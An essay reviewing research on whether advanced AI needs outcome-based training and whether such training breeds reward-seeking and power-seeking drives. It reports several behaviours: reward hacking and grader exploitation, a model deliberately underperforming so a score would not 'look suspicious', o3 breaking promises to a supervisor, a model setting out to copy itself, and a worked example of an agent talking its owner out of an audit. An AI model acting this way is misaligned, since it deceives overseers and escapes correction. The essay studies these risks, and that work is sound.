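Suppose we train a network to predict AlphaZero's next move across its entire training history in Go, then freeze the network's weights and let it play. Copying AlphaZero at one moment in its training is easy, as Byrnes accepts, but copying how it improves is much harder. AlphaZero improves by searching through positions, finishing games and adjusting about 30 million parameters over tens of millions of games. The frozen network would have to reproduce the effects of all those adjustments in its temporary internal activity.

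Byrnes also gave a testable version for chess. An experimenter would train AlphaZero to an Elo rating of 2500, which is grandmaster level, and record everything along the way. The experimenter would then train an ordinary network on that record, freeze it, and test whether it could continue the improvement to 3500. He is confident that the network would fail.

An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed, because it could consider every possible program, find AlphaZero's learning program among them and run it. A real network can only come as close to this as its design allows. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps lead to is to carry them out, and that a system doing so is no longer learning by imitation.

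One critic found a gap in this argument. Developers could write a family of learning programs that update their own weights, then use imitation to find the one that behaves most like a particular person. That program would keep learning because the person does. Byrnes agrees that this could work in principle, but nobody knows how to write a family of programs that includes one that learns the way people do.

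Some researchers have trained networks on records of other programs learning, and report that the networks learned how to learn. Byrnes thinks they mostly learned what the other program had discovered by the end of its record. If you watch a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, and then win on your second try, you have learned how to beat that opponent. A better test would cut the records off early and check whether the network surpasses the best performance in them. One of his readers tried something like this on a very small scale, training a network on 50-step records of a standard method for choosing among slot machines. The network kept learning until step 100. But choosing among slot machines requires little more than a running tally of what each has paid, which is far simpler than inventing a field.

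### Linear algebra in the context window

In Byrnes's other thought experiment, which is about understanding, developers train a language model on a corpus without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. They then put linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask difficult questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail, though he notes that nobody has run the experiment. The concepts of linear algebra, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, are explained in terms of one another, so almost any sentence in the textbooks is meaningless to a reader who doesn't already know some of them.

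His technical reason is that a language model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes its next token. The network consists of layers. If $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is its internal state at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

where $F_\ell$ is the computation that layer $\ell$ performs. Each layer can use only what the previous layer produced, at the current token or earlier ones. Layer 4 at token 72 can draw on layer 3 at token 12, but not on layer 7 at token 12. A longer textbook therefore gives the network more to work on side by side, without giving it more steps in sequence.

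Suppose a network needs four layers to work out a new concept, and each new concept builds on the one before. A network with 100 layers could then work out 25 new concepts in a row before producing its next token. Familiar concepts don't use up layers in this way because pretraining has stored them in the weights, so the early layers can recognize them almost at once.

### Whether writing removes the limit

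When a model writes a token, a result from its last layer becomes an input to its first. A 100-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can take up to 100,000 steps in sequence, which is one reason written reasoning helps so much. But only the tokens pass from the last layer back to the first. If the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits, while the internal state behind it consists of thousands of numbers.

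A reader who debated this with Byrnes argued that a capable model could get around the bottleneck by writing itself well-worded notes. After working out what a matrix is, for example, it could write a short explanation, which its early layers could turn into a representation that the model could use at every later token. Byrnes replied that such notes only add to the textbooks in the context window, which already explain matrices, and that the model processes both with the same weights as before. A person's notes work because the person has changed while writing them. If she could send them to her earlier self, that earlier self would still need weeks of study.

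The reader answered that the model could write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several, and notice which ones weren't helping. Byrnes's reply shows that these explanations would have to suit the model better than any ordinary textbook does, but not that they are impossible. Many new concepts have short definitions in familiar terms. For example, a model that had never seen a matrix could multiply two of them by following the rule one entry at a time. Byrnes grants that a model could carry out any computation this way without understanding it, but he doubts that new mathematics would result. His doubt is plausible for a stack of a hundred unfamiliar concepts, but much less so for a stack of five. Nobody has measured how many layers a concept takes.

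The reader expected models to learn to write such notes through reinforcement learning, so this way around the limit might itself depend on outcome-based training. But the limit comes from the network's design, not its training. Another reader pointed out that a network with a given number of layers can do no more steps in sequence after training on rewards than after training on text. Byrnes accepts this, and he also denies that rewards for verifiable answers can teach a frozen network to learn continually. If serial depth is the obstacle, overcoming it requires a different design or weights that keep changing, not rewards for outcomes.

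### Notes, long contexts and new weights

Tests of learning from context give Byrnes some support. *CL-bench* (2026) gave models 500 collections of unfamiliar material and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, but it is now several generations old and the marking is strict. Each task has about 17 requirements on average, and *From Context to Skills* (2026) explains that an answer to this type of task counts only if it meets every requirement. A model that met each of 17 requirements 92% of the time, independently, would solve 24% of the tasks. So GPT-5.1 may have understood most of what it read and still missed details.

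*From Context to Skills* also describes a way for a model to improve without changing its weights. One copy of the model sets challenges for another, and together they build up a short file of advice about the new material, which the model reads before it answers. The method uses no outside feedback. Byrnes considers notes of this kind inadequate for founding a field, though they may be adequate for a lot of ordinary work.

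Changing the weights is a more direct answer to the depth limit, and it doesn't require a reward. In context distillation, a model with weights $\theta$ reads some material $C$, and a copy with weights $\theta'$ learns to answer a question $x$ in the same way without reading it:

$$\min_{\theta'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_\theta(\cdot \mid C, x)\,\Vert\,P_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

In the earlier illustration, the first round would move the first 25 concepts into the weights. The next round could start from there and reach the next 25.

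The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists context distillation among several promising methods. It also argues that forgetting is less of an obstacle than it used to be, because large pretrained networks lose much less of their earlier skills when they learn new ones than small networks did. The weakest point now is cumulative learning, in which knowing many things makes the next one easier to learn. Each method partly helps with this, and the essay leaves open whether combining them would be enough.

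In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, a set of graded answers and a way to run itself. The model diagnosed a weakness and edited the weights responsible, without any gradient steps. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. But it submitted an edit only when its own tests supported the change, and those tests relied on the graded answers, so information about results still reached the weights without a training run.

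### Deciding what to keep

Byrnes counts repeated self-distillation as real continual learning, since it changes the weights, but he doubts that it could run for long in a sealed box. He gives his reason in an earlier essay, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, which says that progress requires generating new ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on them. Language models already generate ideas well, and distillation could make the ideas accumulate, but without reliable selection, mistakes would accumulate too.

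This is why Byrnes thinks the box needs a ground truth, which would act as the model's objective. Over time the model would learn less and less from human text. If pretraining used $N$ tokens and each century of research in the box adds $n$ more, then after $k$ centuries the human share is

$$\frac{N}{N + kn}$$

When $n$ equals $N$, the share falls to a tenth after nine centuries. Byrnes expects the decency that models pick up from people to fade as the share falls, leaving a system that ruthlessly maximizes the objective. He compares this system to an agent that learns to play Pac-Man by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind once it trains on the score.

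Developers could slow this down by continuing to train the model on human text or on examples of good character. Byrnes thinks character training works only while the model stays close to human writing, because people who promise to be honest in that writing usually are. If they usually lied right after promising, the same training would teach the model to lie. This is a reasonable doubt about training on the model's own promises, but it is less convincing against mixing the original corpus back in, which would stop the human share from shrinking. That would take more computing power than developers might want to use, but under the formula the share doesn't have to fall to zero.

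### Tests that influence can't help to pass

Influence over people helps a system that is rewarded for a year's profits, but it helps much less with several other possible ground truths.

Prediction error is one of them, provided that something else chooses what to observe. A model can predict the result of an experiment and then train on the measured result, as the weather networks did with recorded weather. It isn't rewarded for making the result easier to predict. That changes if the same error also trains the model's choice of experiments. A model rewarded for low error over a year could choose experiments with predictable results or keep its surroundings from changing, and one rewarded for how much it learned would do better with more laboratories. Researchers can avoid this by choosing experiments with a fixed rule, such as always running the affordable experiment on which several copies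 of the model disagree most. But planning only one experiment ahead would miss lines of research that produce useful results only after ten unpromising steps.

A proof checker leaves even less room for influence, though an AI would still benefit from more computing power or a way to exploit a bug in the checker. A checker doesn't measure a theorem's importance. It accepts a proof that 17 × 23 = 391 as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture, so AI mathematicians working in isolation could accumulate correct but useless results. One remedy would be to keep a definition or lemma if it shortens the proofs of many other theorems. This would reward ideas for their later usefulness, but only within mathematics.

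Consistency is the most interesting candidate because Byrnes himself relies on it to explain human progress. People built nearly all of mathematics without proof assistants. He attributes this to discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which he says can improve with practice even without ground truth. This is in tension with his claim that continual learning goes wrong without ground truth. He could reply that discernment is itself an objective, and he does compare it to "an internal loss function". But a preference for ideas that fit together is a very different objective from profit, and it gives a system little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone.

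Judging ideas by whether they fit together can still let wrong ones through. Training on one's own judgment has the same problem as the self-distillation described earlier, which helps only if the model already tends to give correct answers higher probability. The easiest way to remove a contradiction may also be to drop an inconvenient fact. A false lemma in mathematics tends to cause visible problems eventually, but a false idea in macroeconomics or law may never do so. Byrnes sees some truth in the complaint that fields without clear tests have made little progress. He thinks most discovery needs outside evidence to make progress, and discernment to use that evidence and choose what to pursue.

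These alternatives cover mathematics well, and much of the natural sciences if people or fixed rules choose the experiments. They don't cover everything Byrnes has in mind, such as whether a new kind of company can survive or a new military strategy can win. Those outcomes depend on how other people respond, so a consistency check or a proof can't settle them. A model could learn from records of what other companies did, but the most direct test of a strategy without precedent is to try it. That makes open-world consequence rewards tempting for the tasks where influence over people helps most.

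### Whether AI mathematics has produced new concepts

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best available evidence on how far models can go beyond human knowledge. Earlier in the year, Byrnes believed mathematicians agreed that language models had produced impressive proofs but no useful new conceptual frameworks. Since then, models have solved some of the field's most famous problems, and some of their proofs needed constructions that nobody had thought of. So models can produce individual results that do more than rearrange what people have already written. It is harder to say whether they have produced concepts that others can build on.

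The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows that a correct result can still be hard to evaluate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November with the company's model Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, which no human had read through. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it within a day. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard commented that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. Nobody can tell yet whether the proof contains a new and fruitful idea or just an enormous number of familiar steps.

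De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that AI proofs have not yet done this. That is reasonable to want from mathematics, but it concerns what people have learned, and a proof could contain a powerful concept before anyone has recognized it.

Counting solved problems doesn't settle the matter either, because a system could prove very difficult theorems while contributing few concepts, or contribute an important concept whose theorems all look easy. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes his own second-best theorem as shockingly easy to prove. The proof takes a few pages once the right preliminaries are in place, and the preliminaries are easier still. The hard part was presumably seeing which preliminaries to set up. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated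 mathematics*, adds that people who lack understanding can't work out which answers they need. A sealed box therefore needs good concepts to choose its questions as well as to answer them.

People still do much of that choosing. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a British academy's report, which forecasts that human experts will remain essential for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas, though forecasts about AI in mathematics have a poor record. In the lecture slides *Math 2.0* (2026), Terence Tao finds AI astounding where, as in mathematics, results are objectively checkable, no experiments are needed, and a large, high-quality literature is available in digital form. He finds it inadequate at tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data. This pattern fits Byrnes's view that progress depends on a good test,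 but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies have concentrated on mathematics because it is easy to check.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that new insights may not require continual learning, since a model can combine what it already knows in a way nobody has tried. A single breakthrough is therefore weak evidence against Byrnes's view. One of his readers suggested that better evidence would be mathematicians taking concepts directly from a model's reasoning and using them in further theory. The evidence would be stronger still if later models, after training on those concepts, used them to invent others without human help.

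Most of the famous proofs are only weeks or months old, so this may take time to show. It also wouldn't settle whether imitation is enough, because the models that produced these proofs had already been trained on outcomes. But it would show that a system can keep making discoveries when it is judged on whether its proofs are valid, without any reward for its effects in the wider world.

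## Whether outcome-based training produces drives, and whether the kind of reward matters

Even if superhuman systems need a great deal of outcome-based training, Byrnes's argument also requires that this training give them instrumental drives. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a system with a goal about the future has reasons to seek resources and protect itself. But outcome-based training strengthens whatever behavior scored well in the situations the developers set up, rather than installing a goal directly. Seeking resources scores well in only some of those situations.

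### What optimal agents do

The best-known formal result is about ideal agents, not trained ones. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe an environment as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for each state. An optimal agent collects as much reward as it possibly can, where $\gamma$ again sets how much later rewards count. The power of a state $s$ is how well such an agent would do from there on average, over many possible reward functions $R$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

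$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that an optimal agent collects starting from $s$. The formula leaves out the reward for $s$ itself because the agent can't control where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In a state the agent can never leave, such as shutdown, its power is 1/2, the expected value of that state's reward. If it can move to any of $n$ other states and stay there, it will pick the best, so its power is the expected maximum of $n$ random numbers, which is $n/(n+1)$. That is 2/3 for two states and 9/10 for nine.

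Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose an agent must end up in one of ten final states, one of which is shutdown, and cares about its average reward in the long run. If we shuffle any reward function's ten final rewards among the states in every possible way, the highest reward lands on shutdown in one tenth of the shuffles. In the other nine tenths, the best policy avoids shutdown, even though none of these reward functions has anything to do with survival.

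This result makes the classical argument precise, but it doesn't by itself predict how language models will behave. "Most reward functions" means most of the possible ways to assign numbers to states, whereas developers choose particular rewards for particular reasons. The result also depends on the environment. If no state in a closed mathematics exercise gives the agent a bank account, the optimal policy can't include getting one. An optimal policy may also include actions that a model never tries in training, so training never reinforces them. Turner and colleagues left learned policies to future work.

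### What training strengthens

An equation from evolutionary biology is more useful for trained models. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let $s(x,a)$ measure how strongly answer $a$ to prompt $x$ shows some trait, and let $\omega(x,a)$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that answer. If we can judge the trait from the text alone, its average level $T$ changes by

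$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Traits measured inside the network require a second term, because the same answer may show more or less of the trait after the training step.

Now let $s$ be 1 if an attempt acts on an instrumental drive and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q$ be the share of attempts that do. The covariance becomes

$$\Delta T = q(1-q)\left(\bar{\omega}_1 - \bar{\omega}_0\right)$$

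where $\bar{\omega}_1$ is the average factor for attempts that act on the drive and $\bar{\omega}_0$ is the average for the rest. Acting on a drive therefore becomes more common only if some attempts already do it and if their probability grows more than that of the others. Under outcome-based training, it will usually grow more if they scored better.

Training could strengthen a drive even if the drive isn't what improved the score. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues made the reward depend on a hidden quality and gave some answers a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait spread if it was more common among good answers and declined if it was less common. They call this hitchhiking. A model's more determined attempts might solve more problems and also contain more requests for access to other systems. Training would then strengthen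 both the determination and the requests.

Soubki and colleagues also trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggestion, such as that another person had picked answer D, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, it ignored them. The researchers present this as a side effect, since the reward depended only on the answer. But copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing among four options. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training strengthens any behavior that increases reward, intended or not, than that it strengthens useless traits by association.

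The Price equation describes a training step after it has happened. It can't forecast a whole training run, because the link between a trait and success may change as the model improves.

### A checked answer and a year's profit

Comparing two training tasks can show how much the kind of reward matters. In one, a model works on a mathematics problem with a fixed number of tokens and no tools, and a program checks its final answer against the correct one. In the other, a model runs an online shop for a year with a bank account, an email address and a few employees, and its reward is the profit.

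| Action | Checked answer in a closed session | A year's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining resources | More thinking helps, up to the token limit. Money is no use. | More cash, staff and customers usually bring more profit. |
| Avoiding interruption | The model must finish in time, but carrying on afterwards earns nothing. | Each month of closure costs about a month's profit. |
| Influencing the judge | There is nobody to persuade, though a flaw in the checker could help. | Misleading accounts, or goodwill from owners and regulators, could help. |

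Suppose the shop earns \$100,000 a month and the owner wants to close it for one month to audit it. In 80% of training runs the model agrees, and in 20% it talks the owner out of it. The runs with an audit earn \$1.1 million and the others earn \$1.2 million, so the average is \$1.12 million. The policy gradient gives every step of an uninterrupted run a weight of +\$80,000, including the arguments that changed the owner's mind, and every step of an audited run a weight of −\$20,000. Each update makes the model slightly better at avoiding oversight, even though the developers never asked for that.

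Suppose 20% of the attempts at the mathematics problem contain a plea for more computing power. Nobody reads the plea, so 30% of the attempts are right whether or not they contain it. The plea's average weight is therefore zero, or slightly negative in practice because it uses up tokens. Individual batches will reward or punish pleading by chance, but this should roughly cancel out over many batches.

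The instrumental drives in the shop don't require a model that thinks about its reward. A reader of *Physics of RL*, an essay on how training selects patterns of thought, describes an agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent could score very well by forcing the user to exercise and stopping anyone from switching it off. Silver and Sutton proposed similar rewards for a health assistant.

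Law and competition would make some of this behavior unprofitable. Training on a year's profit will discourage fraud that leads to a fine within that year, but not fraud that is discovered later or never. It favors good behavior only to the extent that other people notice bad behavior and respond before the year ends.

The two tasks differ partly in their reward and partly in what the model can reach. Many current tasks with automatically checked answers don't confine the model to a closed environment. A programming agent has a command line, files and often an internet connection, but its reward depends only on whether the code passes its tests. An attempt might succeed because the agent found a password that gave it access to more machines, or because it disabled a timer that would have stopped it. Training would then strengthen those steps just as it strengthens good programming. A verifiable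 answer is therefore reassuring only if the model also works in a closed environment.

### How far a reinforced tendency spreads

The Price equation also holds for prompts outside training. But the model's answers to those prompts aren't scored, so the change in their probabilities depends entirely on how the network generalizes. A model that learned to avoid audits in a shop might avoid them everywhere, or only in retail. A model that learned to try another approach whenever a proof fails might also try another approach when it is refused permission.

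Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known video game experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both habits scored equally well in training, so the reward couldn't determine which one the agent would learn.

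Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model on open reward hacking increased misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. This counts against the hope that what a model learns in one kind of task won't affect its behavior in others. But reward hacking is a form of cheating, even in a closed exercise, so it doesn't follow that the effects of training on honest solutions to mathematics problems would spread in the same way.

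Few experiments have looked for instrumental goals directly. In 2025, He and colleagues compared models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models tuned on human feedback, using tasks in which instrumental goals might appear. They reported cases such as a model that set out to copy itself after being told to make money. The comparison is relevant, but it can't isolate the effect of the reward, because finished models from different developers also differ in size, data and safety training. Alparslan and colleagues avoided that problem by following one model through its training on checked answers. They found that instrumental behavior eventually fell, which is roughly what one would expect if it seldom increases reward in such tasks, though this is a single small test.

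### The grader as a target

Even in a closed mathematics session, the reward depends on the checker as well as the mathematics. A model can list several numbers if the checker accepts any answer that contains the right one, and a confident tone may help if the checker is another language model. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, including one in which a model could tamper with its reward and another in which it graded itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

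Outside such games, current AI systems routinely write the expected test results directly into a program, train on test data and play down problems to score well, according to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had mainly sought to learn how their work was scored.

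A model can learn to exploit a checker without having any concept of one, for example by skipping difficult tests because that has always worked. Højmark and colleagues use the term reward-seeking more broadly, for acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior. This makes it hard to detect, because a model aiming for reward and a model aiming to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

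### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separate the two kinds of model by changing their beliefs. They fine-tune two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compare how often each uses list comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed only its users' preferences would show a gap in the other direction.

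Describing only one party's preferences doesn't work. In early trials, models that read only about the grader's preferences often inferred that users wanted the same thing. Telling a model in the prompt what its grader prefers is no better, because a capable model may recognize the test and choose the answer that looks best.

The researchers first checked the method on three copies of an open model, one trained to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users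 and the leadership, the degree to which the model favored one over the other changed little. Reinforcement learning apparently made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

They also tested something more serious than coding style. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

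| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the same rate before reading any documents as it did after reading the ones about finishing the task, so this result doesn't show that the model lies because it believes the grader wants it to. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it much more honest. That is good news for anyone whose grader rewards honesty, but worrying because the honesty seems to depend on the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a similar pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

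Models trained to reward hack also showed a larger gap. The gap on list comprehensions was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

The o3 result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on OLMo-3 and found no such effect. OLMo-3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its training on checked answers. Alparslan and colleagues saw instrumental behavior fall in the same model. The results may differ because o3 had far more reinforcement learning or far more varied tasks, or because only a more capable model forms useful beliefs about its grader. The o3 result also comes from a single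 run that outsiders can't repeat.

Other frontier models show hints of something similar. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the reward the model earned in training, so the representation affected its behavior. However, a model can be aware of its grader without trying to please it.

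### Why variety favors reward-seeking

An AI could in principle learn separate good habits for each task and never think about grading. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when this doesn't happen. In this model, the AI approaches each attempt either by reasoning about what the grader will reward or by relying on skills specific to the task. It uses an approach more often when that approach scores better, and the more it uses an approach, the faster it improves at it. Improvement in one task also carries over to similar tasks.

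With just one task, reasoning about the grader becomes dominant only if it has an early advantage or improves very quickly. Adding tasks makes this more likely because reasoning about the grader can be practiced on all of them. Suppose developers run 10,000 attempts. If all of them are on spreadsheets, a spreadsheet trick and reasoning about the grader each get 10,000 chances to prove useful. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, the spreadsheet trick gets only 100 chances, but reasoning about the grader still gets 10,000. In the simplified model, reasoning about the grader can start out extremely rare and still become dominant if the tasks are varied enough. The number of tasks needed grows roughly as a power of how rare it was at the start.

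The essay acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that every attempt is one of two types and that skill at the task doesn't help an attempt that also reasons about the grader. One reader pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The same is true of trying to do what the user meant, which is as general as trying to please the grader and scores worse only in tasks where the grader rewards something else. More accurate grading would therefore reduce the advantage of reward-seeking, even when the training tasks are very varied.

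*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this line of thought into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to identify which training pressures make a trait more common, as the Price equation does in evolutionary biology. The researchers have tested it on several training setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

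According to a footnote in *Physics of RL*, much of the analysis would apply equally to seeking power, if seeking power helps in a large enough share of the training tasks. Paying attention to the grader can help in almost any task, whether the reward is a checked answer or a year's profit. Gathering resources helps in the shop and in some programming tasks, but hardly ever in closed mathematics. Adding more varied tasks should therefore encourage reward-seeking almost whatever the tasks are, but encourage resource-seeking only if enough of the added tasks are open ones.

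### How much a reward-seeker would want

Wanting a high score is a narrower goal than wanting resources in general, but it could lead to the same behavior. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that much depends on how long the model thinks an episode lasts, where an episode is the set of actions that share a reward. If a model cares only about its score on the current mathematics problem, it has a few thousand tokens to earn that score, and seizing control of a data center would take too long to help. If the model regards a year of running a company as one episode, it has time for plans on that scale, and some of them could raise its score.

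The length of the task therefore matters separately from what the reward measures. Rewarding each step, as in MONA, would shorten the horizon further. Rewarding a checked answer is less reassuring when the task takes months. An AI system that spends a year on one mathematical conjecture and rents its own computers would have reason to acquire more of them and to stop anyone from ending the project, even though a proof checker decides its reward.

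According to Redwood Research, developers would probably notice a simple reward-seeker before it became dangerous. They could offer it real control of its own reward in an isolated test, and a model that sought only a high current score would accept, even if its developers then decided not to release it. But the model might treat the offer as fake. And if developers kept discarding models that failed such tests, they might eventually select one that gives up reward now to keep its influence later, which Redwood Research calls an influence-seeker. Such a model acts to keep shaping what the deployed system does, which is close to Omohundro's drive for continued operation.

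A harmless-looking reward could produce an instrumental drive this way, but the process has several steps, and nobody has observed it from beginning to end. The o3 experiments are evidence that a model can learn to side with its grader. They can't establish whether approval is the model's final goal or a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both.

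### Can good character survive?

Most developers start with a model that learned from human writing and train it to play a decent character, rather than only rewarding results. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argued that this could produce systems that pursue goals as good scientists, inventors and entrepreneurs do, ambitiously but within moral limits. The reader thought that early character training, with more added as the model keeps learning, was more than 50% likely to prevent later training from overriding that character, but was somewhat less confident about superintelligence.

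People learn to be effective in a similar way. Someone with decent values might work hard to win a contract and get better at winning contracts. If winning turned out to require a bribe, that person would often notice that the contract no longer served the purpose behind it. On this view, existing values affect which lessons a learner takes from success, so a learner can get better at reaching goals without weakening those values.

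The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives this reply some support. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning influence what that training strengthens. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 9% of attempts, cheats successfully in 1% and fails in the rest, and that honest solutions and successful cheating both earn full reward. In a basic policy gradient with one adjustable score for each approach, the honest approach's score rises nine times as much as cheating's because the model tries it nine times as often, and honesty ends up dominant.

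But if the honest approach works only half the time and cheating always works, honesty's head start is temporary. At first, honesty still grows about four times as fast as cheating. Once the model is nearly always honest, its average reward approaches one half, so an honest attempt earns no more than the average, while a cheating attempt still does. With enough further training, cheating will catch up, unless it has become so rare that the model never tries it.

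Byrnes's answer to the reader is the one he gave about the sealed box, that long training would dilute both the human-like starting point and the character training. But dilution matters less than whether the rewards conflict with good character. Rewards for correct proofs hardly ever penalize honesty toward other people, so a modest amount of character training might be enough to preserve it. In the shop, every audit costs \$100,000, and character training has to outweigh that. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a model shows an unwanted trait. If the developers detect resistance to an audit with probability $d$, the penalty works on average only if

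$$d\lambda > \$100{,}000$$

With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed \$200,000. Even then, avoiding the audit in ways the developers can't detect would earn \$100,000 more than accepting it, so training would favor those ways.

The o3 results are better evidence about the human-like starting point than about character training, because that run included no safety training. The late version began as an imitator of human text but still broke its promises most of the time unless it believed the grader valued honesty. Højmark and colleagues worry that character training applied to such a model might only change its beliefs about what its grader rewards. If so, it would be safer to teach good character before the heavy reinforcement learning, when the model is less used to looking for a grader to please, and to avoid rewards that contradict that character afterwards.

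## Whether a superhuman imitator would be free of drives

Even if training on results gives a model instrumental drives, a model that only learned to imitate might have them too, because drives could have more than one source. Byrnes and his optimistic readers disagree about how capable an imitator can become, but they mostly agree that it would be about as mild as the people it copied. That doesn't follow from the claim that training on results produces drives.

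### The case that imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) first argue that training pushes an imitator towards behaving exactly as a person would. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it is unlikely to take control and let everyone die.

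Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) had already proved a similar result in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator starts untrained and can ask the demonstrator what to do, but needs to ask less and less often. The theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of an event when the imitator acts, if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time. But the limit applies to useful events as well as dangerous ones, including discoveries that the demonstrator would almost never have made. It also doesn't cover an imitator that surpasses its demonstrators by sampling at a low temperature, as the chess networks did, because that imitator no longer chooses actions with the probabilities it learned.

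The simple argument also has a gap, because nobody has had the means to gain total control over humanity. The fact that nobody has done it is therefore weak evidence about what people would do if they could. We can more safely assume that few people would want human extinction, since it would kill their own families. But a system could hoard money and resist being switched off without wanting extinction, so the argument is much better evidence against extinction than against instrumental drives.

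### Goals inside the predictor

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that an imitator would be catastrophic anyway. One of them, which they take from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, holds that good prediction requires goal-directed work inside the predictor:

1. An imitator works by predicting what a person would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to pay attention to and what to think about.
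3. These decisions need a goal, which is to predict accurately.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve after taking control of humanity and its resources.
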